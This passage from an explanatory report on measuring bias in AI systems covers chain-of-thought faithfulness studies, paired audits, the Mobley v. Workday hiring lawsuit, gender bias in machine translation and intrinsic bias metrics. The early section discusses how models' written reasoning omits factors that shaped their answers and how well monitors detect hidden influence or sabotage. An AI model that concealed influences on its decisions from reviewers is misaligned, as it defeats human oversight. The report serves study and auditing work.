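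This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the model's answer, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant much. In the loan example, religion may have changed what the model wrote about the debt ratio, which then led to the decision. The reasoning would have been part of the cause and still have hidden the role of religion.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that when one model was given 16 attempts, it mentioned the professor at least once about 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often just incomplete. But repeated attempts made little difference for the small models when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a set of black squares beside the answer. An applicant would also normally see only one explanation.

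### When the task needs the text

A stronger defence of written reasoning is that it should be informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Researchers gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with hints that revealed the answer. Some hints were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with such hints, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown those steps nor mentioned the hint.

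Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the hint, recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. It did almost as well with easy hints, even though the models that used them often failed to acknowledge them.

METR was mainly concerned with dangerous behaviour that requires planning, such as sabotage, and its results are encouraging on that front. Bias in a loan decision can be harder to detect. A model that copies an answer to a hard maths problem leaves signs, because its text contains no real solution, but a model influenced by an applicant's religion can write the same kind of financial argument as one that ignores it.

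Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that the distinction matters even in hard tasks. They used a medical diagnosis task and selected cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then compared how often it was correct with a detail about the patient ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). The share of correct answers that must have depended on the detail is at least

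$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a model is correct 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% without it, $R$ is 20%. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses but almost never appeared in the reasoning as a factor. Sex can be medically relevant, so this isn't evidence of unfairness.

Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, but not for a particular factor to influence that answer. For example, it might need to write out a conversion of laboratory values, but take the patient's age into account without writing anything about it. They expect reasoning to reveal an influence reliably only when the model needs many consecutive steps to work out that influence. Taking account of a name, a religion or a casual tone requires no such steps.

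The difficulty of the task also affects how closely a model follows its own written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by taking problems a model had solved, inserting an error into one step of its reasoning and making it continue from there. Google's Gemma 2 then reached a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school maths, 22% on exam questions and 41% on difficult reasoning puzzles. When it avoided the error, it sometimes corrected it openly, but on the maths problems it almost always continued to the right answer without doing so. Many routine yes-or-no decisions are probably closer to the easy end of this range, where the written reasoning affects the answer least.

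Written reasoning therefore helps catch some kinds of misconduct, especially those that take planning. For the biases in this section, Barez and colleagues have the better case. A bank can't rule out religious bias by reading its model's explanations, however carefully.

### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor without access to a model's internals can still run paired tests, which compare the model's decisions on two versions of an application that are meant to differ in one factor. With enough applications, these tests can show whether the factor changes decisions, in which direction and by how much. If the auditor can also read the model's reasoning, they can measure how often the factor appears among the stated reasons. The results depend on how well the pairs are matched, because rewriting an application to change its tone may change other things too.

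Outputs alone cannot establish what caused an individual decision. Bürger and colleagues explain that some people would have received the same answer without the factor, and a single answer doesn't show who they are. An auditor could submit both versions of Miguel Garcia's application a thousand times each to find out whether religion changes his chances, but would still not know whether religion caused the rejection he received.

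An auditor can't show that a model has no hidden biases, because the search covers only the factors that people have proposed or models have generated. Paired tests also don't reveal the process inside the model through which a factor affects the answer.

Even the reasoning is often unavailable. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. If a summary doesn't mention religion, readers can't tell whether the full reasoning did. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the full text, because without that access, nobody outside the companies can check their claims about it. They also report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6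 Astra's reasoning could be monitored, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

Paired tests would work even on a model that wrote no reasoning, but they require permission to submit hundreds or thousands of altered applications to the system that makes the decisions. A rejected applicant has only one application, one decision and at most one explanation, which is not enough to run such a test.

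## The lawsuit over Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley alleges that employers turned him down more than 100 times through Workday's software, which companies use to collect and sort job applications. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in San Francisco, claiming that its artificial intelligence discriminates against applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. *Mobley v. Workday* is one of the most closely watched attempts to show that a hiring system has harmed real applicants. Proof of such harm would be evidence at level 3 or 4. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

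### A hundred rejections

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) summarised Mobley's allegations. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, has worked in finance, IT support and customer service, and has anxiety and depression. The jobs he applied for included one at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing equivalent work on a contract, and one at the insurer Unum, where he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

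Mobley's résumé gives clues to his race and age without stating either. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, one of the two historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's tests, though the models in those tests favoured candidates with links to the colleges.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness for the scale of the business: more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

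$$(1 - 0.076)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or about one in 2,700. But applicants differ, and so do jobs. For someone with a 2% chance each time, the probability is 13%. Biased software could lower a person's chances to 2%, and so could strong competition or a prejudiced employer.

The speed of the Unum rejection suggests that a program sent it. The program may have applied a simple rule that the employer had set, such as requiring a licence, without using artificial intelligence.

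### What the judge has allowed

Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history from the University of Michigan's Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In July 2024 she allowed part of a revised version to proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let Mobley pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so she found only that the case was plausible.

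In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. She wrote in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the standard for this step is low and that its only direct consequence is a notice to potential members. To qualify, they must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

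The definition excludes anyone whom the software screened using only the employer's own criteria. Lin compared that to an employer sorting applicants by age in a spreadsheet, for which the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable.

To win a disparate impact case, the plaintiffs have to identify a hiring practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Lin held that those who want a court order to stop the practice need only show that it denied them the chance to compete on an equal footing and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they would have got the job. The case could therefore succeed on level 3 evidence of biased scores. Claims for money may depend on each person's qualifications, which would require evidence closer to level 4.

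Workday has also argued that the federal age law doesn't cover job applicants. Lin rejected that argument in 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt mainly with California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that such software can treat medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of illness. Testing the software by swapping the names on résumés would not detect this kind of bias.

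Lin threw out an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a claim about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission, not because of the strength of the evidence.

### Three features

Workday's court filings of 10 November 2026 name three challenged features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

| Feature | What it does | Origin |
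|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement, and labels the match strong, good, fair or low | Workday |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application meets a job's requirements | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants for open jobs | HiredScore |

Workday says that the features were trained on different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. In July 2025 Lin still included applicants scored by HiredScore's features in the collective, and put off considering the differences until a later stage. A past applicant whom Fetch omits may never find out, because a recruiter who isn't shown that person has no reason to send a rejection.

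It is not publicly known whether any of the three uses a language model. Workday told the court that Candidate Skills Match "utilizes artificial intelligence" to extract and compare skills, which could describe a language model or an older technique. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, refers to "LLM bias-testing", but that is the firm's wording, and the passages it quotes from the court's order do not mention language models. Biases measured in GPT-3.5 or Claude are therefore weak evidence about Workday's products. The software is a black box to applicants because it is secret, whether or not Workday's engineers understand how it works.

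The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so it learns to prefer similar people. Workday denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, the flaw would resemble the one in Amazon's abandoned program.

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools consider only qualifications and are not trained to identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, it does not settle a disparate impact claim, because a program that rewards familiarity with new software could give older applicants lower scores without estimating anyone's age. The court would then have to consider whether the skill matters for the job.

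### Evidence the plaintiffs could not get

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own tests for bias. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, code and results of those tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, she based the ruling on Workday's statements that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator.

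The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers conversations with lawyers but not facts about software. They also argued that Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its testing in a public fact sheet and by sharing 2023 test data for Spotlight with an outside auditor. Beeler rejected these arguments, and Lin upheld her decision on 24 June.

The ruling also restricts Workday, since a company that cites favourable test results in its defence risks having to disclose the data behind them, Houston Harbaugh warns. Outside court, Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Yet when Mobley requested the group-membership data used to evaluate the models for bias, Workday replied that "no such data exists". Beeler accepted this reply in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of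 California. The two statements may be compatible, since a tester can, for example, estimate race and sex from names. But the privilege prevents outsiders from checking how Workday ran its tests.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that each customer owns its data under Workday's contracts, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

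A year earlier, Lin had expected fewer difficulties. Workday hosts the data, and its contracts allow access under a court order. The company had confirmed it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. But Lin was considering how to notify applicants, not whether Workday had to produce the records as evidence.

The plaintiffs won access to the workforce demographic reports that Workday files with the US government, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. These reports may show what the company knew about possible disparities, but they cover only employees, so they cannot show how the software scored applicants who were not hired.

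Some of the missing evidence may be the plaintiffs' own fault. In January 2026, a week before a major deadline, they asked for six more months, blaming Workday for late or incomplete disclosure, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Law360 reports that Lin said the evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

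### Who was scored, and how old were they?

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and one person's applications can hardly show a disparity between groups.

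Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. It also says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not.

The numbers support Workday up to a point. If they are typical, only about 18% of the employers that these applicants approached used any of the features. But most people apply for more than one job. If each application had an independent 18% chance of going to an employer with a feature switched on, the chance that all of a person's ten applications avoided one would be

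$$0.82^{10} \approx 0.14$$

so about 86% of such people would have sent at least one application to an employer that used a feature. This is only a rough guide, because an employer may not use the feature for every job. It suggests that many members could have been scored, but it can't identify them. Applicants do not see their scores, so a lack of evidence from them is not a sign that nobody scored them.

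Workday's second argument is that the data disclosed in the case contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is accurate, it is a serious problem for the age claim, because the plaintiffs have to prove both a disparity and its cause. It would be less damaging to the race and sex claims, where the expert may have had usable data, although those claims need proof of causation too.

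Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work histories could be used to estimate age. Such estimates are imperfect because some people graduate late and others leave the year off their applications. Workday said some plaintiffs had omitted signs of their age. The estimates might still be accurate enough to compare large groups, if the plaintiffs can get the applications.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. The declarations show that employers can reject these applicants without Workday's AI. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections from every kind of employer, so the declarations don't show whether the AI made rejection more likely.

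A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two kinds of employer. If $r$ is a rejection rate, the effect of switching on a feature is approximately

$$D = (r_{\text{on, older}} - r_{\text{on, younger}}) - (r_{\text{off, older}} - r_{\text{off, younger}})$$

With invented numbers:

| Employers | Older applicants rejected | Younger applicants rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
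| Feature on | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| Feature off | 94% | 92% | 2 points |

Here $D$ is 2 points. Older applicants do worse whether or not employers use the feature, and where employers do use it, the feature is associated with half of the gap. Employers that buy such features may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be more convincing. Both comparisons need applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing, as well as the employers' decisions and the dates on which each feature was active.

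### Do recruiters make the decisions?

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's responsibility only job by job.

The plaintiffs reply that the software takes part in the decision. In 2024 Lin found this plausible, partly because Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In 2025 she added that the claim does not depend on automatic rejection, since a low score passed to a recruiter could also disadvantage an applicant. Both rulings were on allegations, and she has not yet decided how much recruiters rely on the scores.

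Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated language models that preferred certain races. The participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time. If recruiters behave similarly, leaving the final decision to a human gives little protection against a biased recommendation.

The 90% is a maximum, and following a recommendation is not the same as being influenced by it. Suppose that people would pick a certain candidate 60% of the time without advice and 90% of the time when a program recommends that candidate. The program has then changed 30 choices in 100, although people followed it in 90. The relevant quantity is

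$$P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{recommended}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{no advice})$$

In a simulated task, researchers can randomly assign the advice each person receives. They can also add a bias of known size, which nobody can do with a commercial product. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that biased advice can lead a human reviewer to make biased decisions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about any particular employer. Unlike the participants, a recruiter has to work with the person they choose and may know from experience that the scores are often wrong, so they could rely on the scores less. But a recruiter with hundreds of applications could rely on them more, reading only the applications with the best scores and leaving the rest without human review.

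The experiment also used models that the researchers had made biased. It can't show that Workday's software is biased, or that a recruiter followed the software in Mobley's case. To show that, the plaintiffs would need employers' records of which applications recruiters opened and how often they advanced people with low scores. Workday's defence would be strong if recruiters ignored the labels, but if they almost never advanced anyone labelled "low", it would matter little whether a recruiter or the software formally rejected the applicant.

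### Legal duties to explain and audit

US discrimination law lets people sue over a hiring decision, but it generally leaves them to find the evidence. Some states have added rules about AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut haven't been able to use an automated tool's involvement as a defence against a discrimination claim. From October 2027, they will also have to tell applicants what a tool is for and what data it uses. A separate California lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether consumer-reporting law already requires more disclosure of the profiles and scores that hiring software creates.

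New York City has gone further on audits with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law requires a yearly independent bias audit for certain automated hiring tools and advance notice to candidates. The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of impact ratio that Anzenberg and colleagues calculated for Eightfold. Employers must publish a summary. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation.

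The law has been weak in practice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Mills, the city misrouted complaints and reviewed the published audits only superficially. The responsible department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can argue, much as Workday does, that its recruiters make the decisions and no audit is necessary.

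European law focuses on explaining decisions to individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

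The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data the company had used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is essentially the same logic as a paired test, but a complicated formula would not be. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

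Hiring software that only advises recruiters may still be covered, despite the restriction to fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A European applicant could use that argument against an employer or supplier who pointed to a human reviewer, but would need some evidence that the employer relied heavily on the software's output.

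Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. The Act lists recruitment as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The proposal did not change the start date for Article 86, but it would delay the rules that define a high-risk system, so employers could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

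None of these European rights helps Mobley, whose case is about US jobs and US law. Similar rights in the United States would help most with finding out who was scored, because applicants could ask. They would help less with proving a disparity, because thousands of separate explanations, some perhaps unfaithful, do not provide a comparison between groups.

An audit like New York's is better suited to showing a disparity. Because the law requires the audit, a company would also find it harder to claim it as confidential legal advice. Houston Harbaugh makes this point about regulatory testing in general. But Local Law 144 does not require figures on age or disability, so even perfect enforcement would not fill the largest gap in the Workday case. That would take an audit that covers age and links real applicants' scores to employers' decisions.

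The plaintiffs could test whether a sign of age affects the software's label without knowing any real applicant's age. An expert with access to Candidate Skills Match could submit the same application twice, changing only the graduation year from 1995 to 2015, and see whether the label changed. This test would miss a bias that works through skills or length of experience. Neither Local Law 144 nor the European rules give rejected applicants the access needed to run it.

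## Machine translation and the cost of correcting gender

Machine translation is easier to study from outside than hiring software, since anyone can put a sentence into Google Translate and time how long the result takes to correct. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct machine translations. The corrections took about twice as long when the text had to refer to women as when it had to refer to men.

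Such measurements are rare. Savoldi and colleagues searched the main archive of research on language technology and found 105 papers on gender in machine translation. Only 24 involved people, and 18 of those just asked them to judge the output.

### A choice that English leaves open

"I am a nurse" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but the Italian translation has to. A woman is "un'infermiera" and a man is "un infermiere". "I am happy" becomes "sono contenta" for a woman and "sono contento" for a man. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) explain that Italian marks gender on articles, adjectives and some verb forms as well as nouns, so a sentence about one person may need several matching endings. Translating into Spanish or German requires similar choices.

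A translation program picks likely words, and masculine forms are more common in its training text. More of the people mentioned there are men, and the masculine is also the traditional form for mixed groups and people of unknown gender. If 60% of comparable sentences in the training text are masculine, a program that always picks the most likely wording will use the masculine every time. Stereotypes sometimes have the opposite effect, as when a program translates "nurse" as feminine. The gender can also be inconsistent, as in one Italian translation that Rescigno and colleagues annotated, where the same person is feminine in the first clause and masculine in the second.

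A masculine default isn't always a mistake, because a human translator who knew nothing about the nurse might also write the masculine "infermiere". But a woman who translates her own CV has to correct the masculine forms, and a man usually doesn't.

### The same sentence, corrected twice

Savoldi and colleagues ran English sentences through Google Translate and gave each translation to two people. One made sure that it referred to women, and the other that it referred to men. Each participant corrected about 15 sentences of each kind, never the same translation twice, and the order varied, so slow workers or tiredness are unlikely to explain the results. The participants were 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students, and none of them knew the purpose of the study. They had instructions to make only essential changes. An online editing tool recorded their time, and the researchers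 calculated an edit rate:

$$\text{edit rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved}}{\text{words in the corrected translation}}$$

One of the sentences was "The doctor and some of the patients had signed off to purchase it." Suppose the program translates it into Spanish with masculine forms:

| Version | Spanish | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | El doctor y algunos de los pacientes se habían apuntado para comprarlo. | 0 |
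| Feminine | **La doctora** y **algunas** de **las** pacientes se habían apuntado para comprarlo. | 4 |

The feminine version requires replacing four of 12 words, an edit rate of 33%. An editor can easily make the doctor feminine but leave the patients masculine. The dataset's own "feminine" translation contained this error, and Savoldi and colleagues had to revise it.

The study used three kinds of sentence: biographies with a clue to gender (such as "she" or "he"), biographies without one, and first-person sentences from talks. The table gives the total time and average edit rate for 250 sentences.

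| Sentences | Language and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edit rate, feminine | Edit rate, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with a clue | Italian, professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| First-person, from talks | Italian, professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Biographies without a clue | Italian, professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
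| Biographies without a clue | Spanish, professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Biographies without a clue | German, professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Biographies without a clue | Italian, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 12.7 | 4.0 |

The feminine versions took longer in every row, from 36% longer for biographies with a clue to more than four times as long in German. On average they took 2.2 times as long and had 3.2 times the edit rate. (The edit-rate figure in the paper's introduction is four times, but the paper's averages give 3.2.) The students worked faster than the professionals because they mostly fixed gendered words and left clumsy phrasing alone, which makes their results a cleaner measure of the effort of correcting gender.

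The feminine version took longer mainly because more sentences needed changes. On average, people changed 221 of the 250 sentences for the feminine version and 64 for the masculine. Each changed sentence took about 40 seconds in the feminine version and 64 seconds in the masculine, probably because more of the masculine edits fixed errors unrelated to gender.

The timing records zero seconds for any sentence that nobody changed, although someone has to read it to see that it is fine. If reading each of these sentences took 10 seconds, the averages would be about 2 hours 32 minutes for the feminine and 1 hour 39 minutes for the masculine, so the feminine would take about 1.5 times as long. "Twice as long" may therefore overstate the gap, but the edit rates don't have this problem.

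### Who pays for the extra work

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the financial cost, using the three sets of Italian sentences that professionals had corrected. They assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 per word. Under one common pricing scheme, correcting a machine translation costs 35% of the full rate if the edit rate is below 10, and 40% if it is between 10 and 20. The average edit rates were 10.9 for the feminine and 4.6 for the masculine. For 250 sentences, the customer would pay €202.63 for the feminine version, 14% more than the €177.30 for the masculine.

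That difference exists only because the feminine edit rate is just above 10. At 9.9, the two prices would be the same. Under another common scheme, the price depends only on the length of the text, so the customer pays €177.30 either way and the translator does about 71 minutes of extra work unpaid. These amounts are calculated from published rates, not taken from actual bills.

The study did, however, measure the time people lost correcting the translations, which is a quality-of-service harm. It comes closer to level 4 than any other study of bias described so far, because it measured this harm in a product that millions of people rely on. But the study was an experiment, and two features of its design make it hard to say how much time ordinary users lose.

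Professional translators took the place of most ordinary users in the study, and they knew in advance which gender to produce. A woman with weak Italian might not notice the errors, and so would spend no time correcting them, but she might send out a CV that describes her as a man. Savoldi and colleagues therefore consider their results conservative.

The choice of sentences probably has the opposite effect. Every sentence mentioned at least one person whose gender had to be translated, which is typical of biographies and CVs but not of recipes or manuals. Savoldi and colleagues argue that sparser mentions would only make the bias harder to detect. But the bias would also take less work to correct, so the averages are not a reliable estimate for all translation. The study also tested only one program.

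### Translation systems in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find a masculine default. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, and found that every system used masculine forms more often for neutral job titles. The bias varied by occupation, but it went beyond the real gender differences between occupations. Ngo, Li and Sakaguchi, in *Towards Equitable Translation*, had ten language models translate sentences such as "I am Italian" into four European languages, and most produced masculine forms more often.

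Further training can reduce the masculine default. According to *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 and the translation model TowerBase chose the masculine about 85% of the time when the English didn't indicate gender. TowerInstruct, a version of Tower trained to follow instructions, chose the feminine about 25% of the time. Even when the English indicated gender, Llama 2, an older model from 2023, translated it correctly for 81% of men but only 23% of women.

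More recent models differ widely. For *HALF* (2025), Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues scored eight models on gender in translation from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.81, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.70 and GPT-4.1 0.64, while the small open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.16.

Translation systems can also avoid choosing a gender by using neutral wording or offering both versions. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025) found that a handful of systems translated a singular "they" neutrally, but that most ignored ambiguity. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT offers alternatives more often than Google Translate, although its first answer shows a similar masculine tendency. A chatbot user who knows about the problem can also state her gender in the prompt, which takes a few seconds.

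None of these studies timed people at work, so they can't show whether the cost of correction has fallen since 2024.

### Bias scores and actual effort

Researchers usually measure this bias automatically. They compare a program's translation with a feminine and a masculine version written by people, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. The bias score is the difference:

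$$\text{BLEU}_F - \text{BLEU}_M$$

Savoldi and colleagues checked whether the size of this difference matched the extra work on each sentence. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in either. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because different people corrected the two versions of each sentence, and even the extra time and extra edits correlated at only 0.54.

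Differences in BLEU and editing time are less noisy over whole sets of sentences, but they still don't match well. The difference in BLEU was 11.0 points for Spanish and 10.2 for German, yet the feminine versions took 59 extra minutes to correct in Spanish and 102 in German. The difference in BLEU was smallest, at 2.0 points, for biographies with a clue to gender, which also needed the least extra work. A developer could therefore use BLEU to spot a serious problem, but not to estimate how much extra work it causes.

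Minutes and euros are also easier to interpret. Harvey and colleagues interviewed practitioners about measuring representational harms, and one complained that a test gives you a number but no way to tell "when will this number become problematic?"

### Bias inside a model and bias in its use

BLEU at least measures a program's output, which is what users see. Measures of bias inside a model are less direct, and the evidence that they predict effects in use is mixed.

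The best-known test of this link is by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They studied word embeddings. A common measure of bias in these, called WEAT, compares how close a word $w$ is to a set of male words $A$ and a set of female words $B$:

$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(w, b)$$

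The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, its score is the difference, 0.2. WEAT then compares the scores of two groups of words, such as words about careers and words about family.

The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, built applications from them and measured the bias in those applications. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, bias in the embeddings did not reliably correlate with bias in the applications. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with one type of embedding and absent with another. For English hate speech, its direction depended on how the researchers had changed the embeddings.

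One objection is that the two measurements often concerned different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that a test about men and mathematics need not predict mistakes about doctors and secretaries. When they matched the words across the two measurements, they found moderate to high correlations for some applications and little or none for others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that a strong correlation vanished when the internal measure used a different dataset from the application.

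Two studies of newer models support a stronger link. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared which occupation a model linked to a pronoun when it continued a text and when it answered a multiple-choice question. Across occupations, the biases in the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.94. But both measurements used the model's outputs on the same sentences, and a correlation doesn't show the size of a bias. Llama 3 8B's average bias on unambiguous sentences was 28% when it continued the text and 7% when it answered the question, although it still favoured the same gender for most occupations.

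Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues provide better evidence in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) because they changed the models. They trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The models' predictions about credit, employment and income then became fairer in most settings, so reducing a stereotype can make a closely related decision fairer.

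An unrelated or weakly related decision may not change at all. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models to estimate the social status of people with certain Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for applications that differed only in the surname hardly changed. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.20. That estimate is imprecise with so few models, but Gemini's result alone shows that a model can have a strong association that hardly affects its decisions.

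Results from one use may not carry over to another either. Mekky and colleagues tested their eight models in nine fields and concluded that low bias in one did not predict low bias in the rest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.16 for translation but 0.78 on a test of how it writes about men and women. Some fields are related, though. Correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.7 between translation and hiring and about −0.9 between translation and court cases. Much of the negative correlation comes from the small Llama models, which were so bad at judging court cases that they did about equally badly for every group, which counts as fair.

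Finding a bias in a model's internals is therefore a reason to test the application, but it can't replace that test. Karvonen and Marks, for example, changed a model's activations and then measured its hiring decisions. Information about gender inside a model is also not necessarily a flaw. A translation program needs it to translate "she is a nurse" correctly. Removing all of it could make translations worse for women, and only checking the translations would show whether it does.

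## Changing names and gender in ChatGPT conversations and social-care notes

Most of the tests so far used prompts that researchers wrote, which may not resemble what people really type. Two studies started with real records instead. One replayed ChatGPT conversations under different user names. The other took social workers' notes about older people in London, switched each person's gender and had language models summarise both versions. Both are paired tests, like those that swap names on résumés, but they compare passages of ordinary writing, in which differences are harder to count than in yes-or-no answers.

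### Replaying chats under another name

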